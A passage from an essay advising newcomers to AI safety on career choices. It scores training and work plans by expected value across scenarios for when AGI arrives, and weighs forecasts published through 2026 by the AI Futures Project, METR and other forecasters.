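B, the best of the three fixed plans, scores 3.25.

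These numbers assume that switching has little downside. She has a 50% chance of needing to switch, so a switch could set her back by 0.9 units before the policy lost its lead over B. Switching might mean a drop in income and a year's wait for the next round of PhD applications. She might also never switch. If there's a 40% chance that she would stay in her first job out of habit, the policy's score falls to 3.22, slightly below B's. Writing down the condition for switching in advance, and telling a friend or mentor about it, would make this less likely.

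Mowshowitz (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully. That is reasonable for an AI company or a government. For a newcomer, the first condition would rule out nearly all training, even though Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%. Other people can cover the early scenario while the newcomer prepares for a later one.

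### Learning along the way

A newcomer's plan also affects how good her next estimates will be. The commenter who objected to planning for a certain date pointed out that revisiting a plan won't help her much if she has learned little from following it.

The value of learning can be measured in the same units as everything else. Suppose B's score of 3.25 is the average of two cases she thinks equally likely. B is worth 5 if research suits her and 1.5 if it doesn't, while A is worth 2.5 either way. Without further evidence, she should choose B. If she could find out from a trial project whether research suits her, she would choose B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 3.75. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 units, and she should do it even if it reduces her later impact by 5%. But if B were worth 2.6 even when research didn't suit her, she would choose B whatever the result,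 and the trial would be worth nothing.

An aspiring researcher should usually put more effort into gathering evidence about her own abilities than about AGI. She can read the latest forecasts whatever job she has, but nobody else will find out for her whether she is good at research.

The commenter who applied the 37% rule to exploring got different answers depending on when exploring had begun, and a formula shows why. The exact fraction is 1/e, where e is about 2.718. With T years left until AGI and p years already spent exploring, the rule leaves

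(T + p)/e − p

years. Each past year that counts as exploring removes about 0.63 years of future exploring, and with 15 years left nothing remains once p reaches 8.7.

The rule solves the "secretary problem", in which an employer interviews applicants in random order and treats anyone but the best as a failure. With many applicants, it finds the best one 37% of the time. Choosing a career isn't much like this. The second-best career may be almost as good as the best, which alone changes the answer a lot. If there are 100 applicants of evenly spread quality and the employer wants the highest quality on average, she should pass over only about the first ten. Exploring can also produce useful work. And a newcomer doesn't know T, which is why she was doing Kidd's exercise.

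It makes more sense to stop exploring when the next trial is unlikely to change her choice. The same commenter suggested "hill-climbing", or taking whichever opportunity looks best at the time. This is simpler, but as the commenter noted, she must still decide whether "best" means the most impact now or the fastest growth in skill.

### Forecasts since 2023

The commenter who proposed policies had noticed that people's timelines kept getting shorter, and advised newcomers to allow for the same happening to theirs. Kidd's rule against predictable changes of mind implies that newcomers who expect this should shorten their timelines now.

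But a long run of changes in one direction doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose a newcomer gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. She could consistently expect a 90% chance that next year's evidence will raise her estimate to 32% and a 10% chance that it will lower her estimate to 12%, because the average is still 30%. Most people in her position would see their timelines shorten slightly, and a few would see them lengthen a lot.

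Forecasts have also moved in both directions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for AGI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The group's forecasts then began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of software task AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half.

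Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They got similar dates from both, which made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they made a much bigger change. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company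 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and the group itself is calling for a pause. A newcomer who accepts a 50% forecast but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past 2027 should lower the forecast to 40%.

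In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with what people were inferring from them. He suspects that more computing power for experiments explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. But OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models rather than return to an older one, and Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of about 1.3 times from their answers. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. If AI is slow to master other work because the data are hard to collect, automating AI research won't bring AGI as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects. A newcomer could then find that junior research jobs disappear in 2028 while the problems she trained for last another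 decade.

Other forecasts put AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining the 80% and 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. AGI here means AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

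The institute finished its survey in May, before METR's report, and its panel has tended to expect slow progress. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. According to METR, a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone, including him, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

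So the commenter's advice to expect shorter timelines would have served people well on average, though not in the second half of 2025. Todd's response to his errors was better than always subtracting a few years. He found two specific causes, one of which was expecting the fast progress since 2024 to slow to its earlier rate. After he corrected for both, his forecasts became more accurate.

### New dates for a newcomer in December 2026

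Moving Kidd's dates forward by the time that has passed would give roughly 2031, 2036 and 2046, but 2031 is now too late to represent an early arrival. In January, Forethought used 2027, 2035 and 2045 as scenarios for the full automation of AI research, but a newcomer planning for 2027 would now have only a year.

A better default is 2028, 2033 and 2045. The first date covers arrival before 2030, which would leave her time for little except work she could start almost immediately. The second covers 2030 to 2038, when a year or two of training would have had time to prove useful, but someone starting a PhD next autumn might only just have finished. The third covers everything later, though anyone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should add a date around 2060.

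The table uses the same invented impacts as the worked example and changes only the credences. The top row is for someone whose forecast is near the short end of the AI Futures Project's November range. The middle row is close to what Kidd said in January, and the bottom row follows the institute's experts. The 0.2 missing from the bottom row is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

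| Credences in 2028, 2033, 2045 | A: start work now | B: train for a few years | C: long PhD route | Work now, train later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.15 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.2, 0.45, 0.35 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.6 | 2.35 | 4.53 | 7.35 | 4.45 |

The PhD is the worst choice in the top row and by far the best in the bottom row. Forecasters who have thought hard about AGI disagree so much that the decision can reverse depending on whose forecast a newcomer uses, so she has to form her own view.

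The top row overstates the value of starting work now, because she has only one or two years before the earliest date, while the original example allowed about four. Suppose she could do only 1 unit of good by 2028 if she started now, and none if she trained first. Training first would then have an expected value of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for starting work now, even with a 70% credence in 2028. A shorter forecast can strengthen the case for training if it leaves too little time to achieve anything else. Working now and training later still has the highest expected value, at 2.3.

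### When to ignore a new forecast

Some people think newcomers should pay far less attention to timelines. They argue that a plan that depends on every new forecast is too fragile to be worth following, and that some work, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, makes sense whether AGI is three years away or fifteen. They have seen people abandon a project whose impact would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for a quicker one, and end up with something worse. People who do this often treat the median date as a deadline, as if the project would achieve nothing until it was complete and AGI could not arrive after the median.

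This is good advice for small updates. If someone with the middle row's credences moves ten percentage points towards 2028, working first becomes better than B, but staying with B lowers her expected impact by only about 1%. The AI Futures Project aims to publish new forecasts every quarter. Anyone who took a month to rethink her career after each one would spend a third of her time doing so.

The advice is less convincing for someone about to start a five-year PhD, whose expected value varies fivefold across the table. She needs a rough forecast before she starts and some idea of what would make her leave. After that she can ignore most of the news. It would help to work out beforehand how far her credences would have to move to change the decision. In the original example, A overtakes B only when the credence in the earliest date passes two thirds, so an update from 30% to 45% would be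 no reason to drop her training.

### If everyone chooses the same plan

Kidd suggested imagining the whole field following his method, and one commenter pictured every newcomer doing a PhD. The field would produce less research in the meantime, so machine learning researchers outside it would have less to read, criticise and build on. But it would produce less low-quality research, and the students would publish papers that might draw more academics into the field.

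The immediate loss might be smaller than it sounds, because organisations already have more junior applicants than they can supervise. Many who left for a PhD would not have found a job anyway. A shortage of PhD supervisors would be a bigger problem. If 2,000 people finished fellowships each year and all began five-year PhDs, there would be 10,000 students within five years, more than six times the field's current staff. Few would get a supervisor who knew much about AI safety, and the PhD would be worth less than each of them had estimated.

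At the moment, a rush in the opposite direction seems more likely. Newcomers read the same forecasts, so a dramatic update can lead thousands of them to choose quick projects in the same week. Mowshowitz thinks the November updates went in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. If too many people switched to quick projects, the field would neglect work that has to start early to be useful later. Forethought's examples include building up AI safety research in China and supporting politicians in junior offices who may later hold more powerful ones.

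One way to coordinate is for people who already know the field well to concentrate on early AGI, while most newcomers lean towards later scenarios. Forethought thinks that funders, too, may achieve more if AGI comes later. Employers also matter, because someone who joins a team working on short timelines adds to that work even if her own forecast is long. A commenter noted in 2023 that teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and the startup Conjecture would be doing such work whatever any newcomer decided.

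Training programmes could do more, because they see hundreds of plans. A programme could ask each participant to score two or three plans, publish the totals, and let people revise their choices. Those who were nearly indifferent between plans should switch first. In the middle row of the table, someone who gave up B for the PhD would lose only 5% of her expected impact, while someone with a job offer from a good team might lose half. Funders could offset the smaller losses with stipends for whichever kind of work had too few people.
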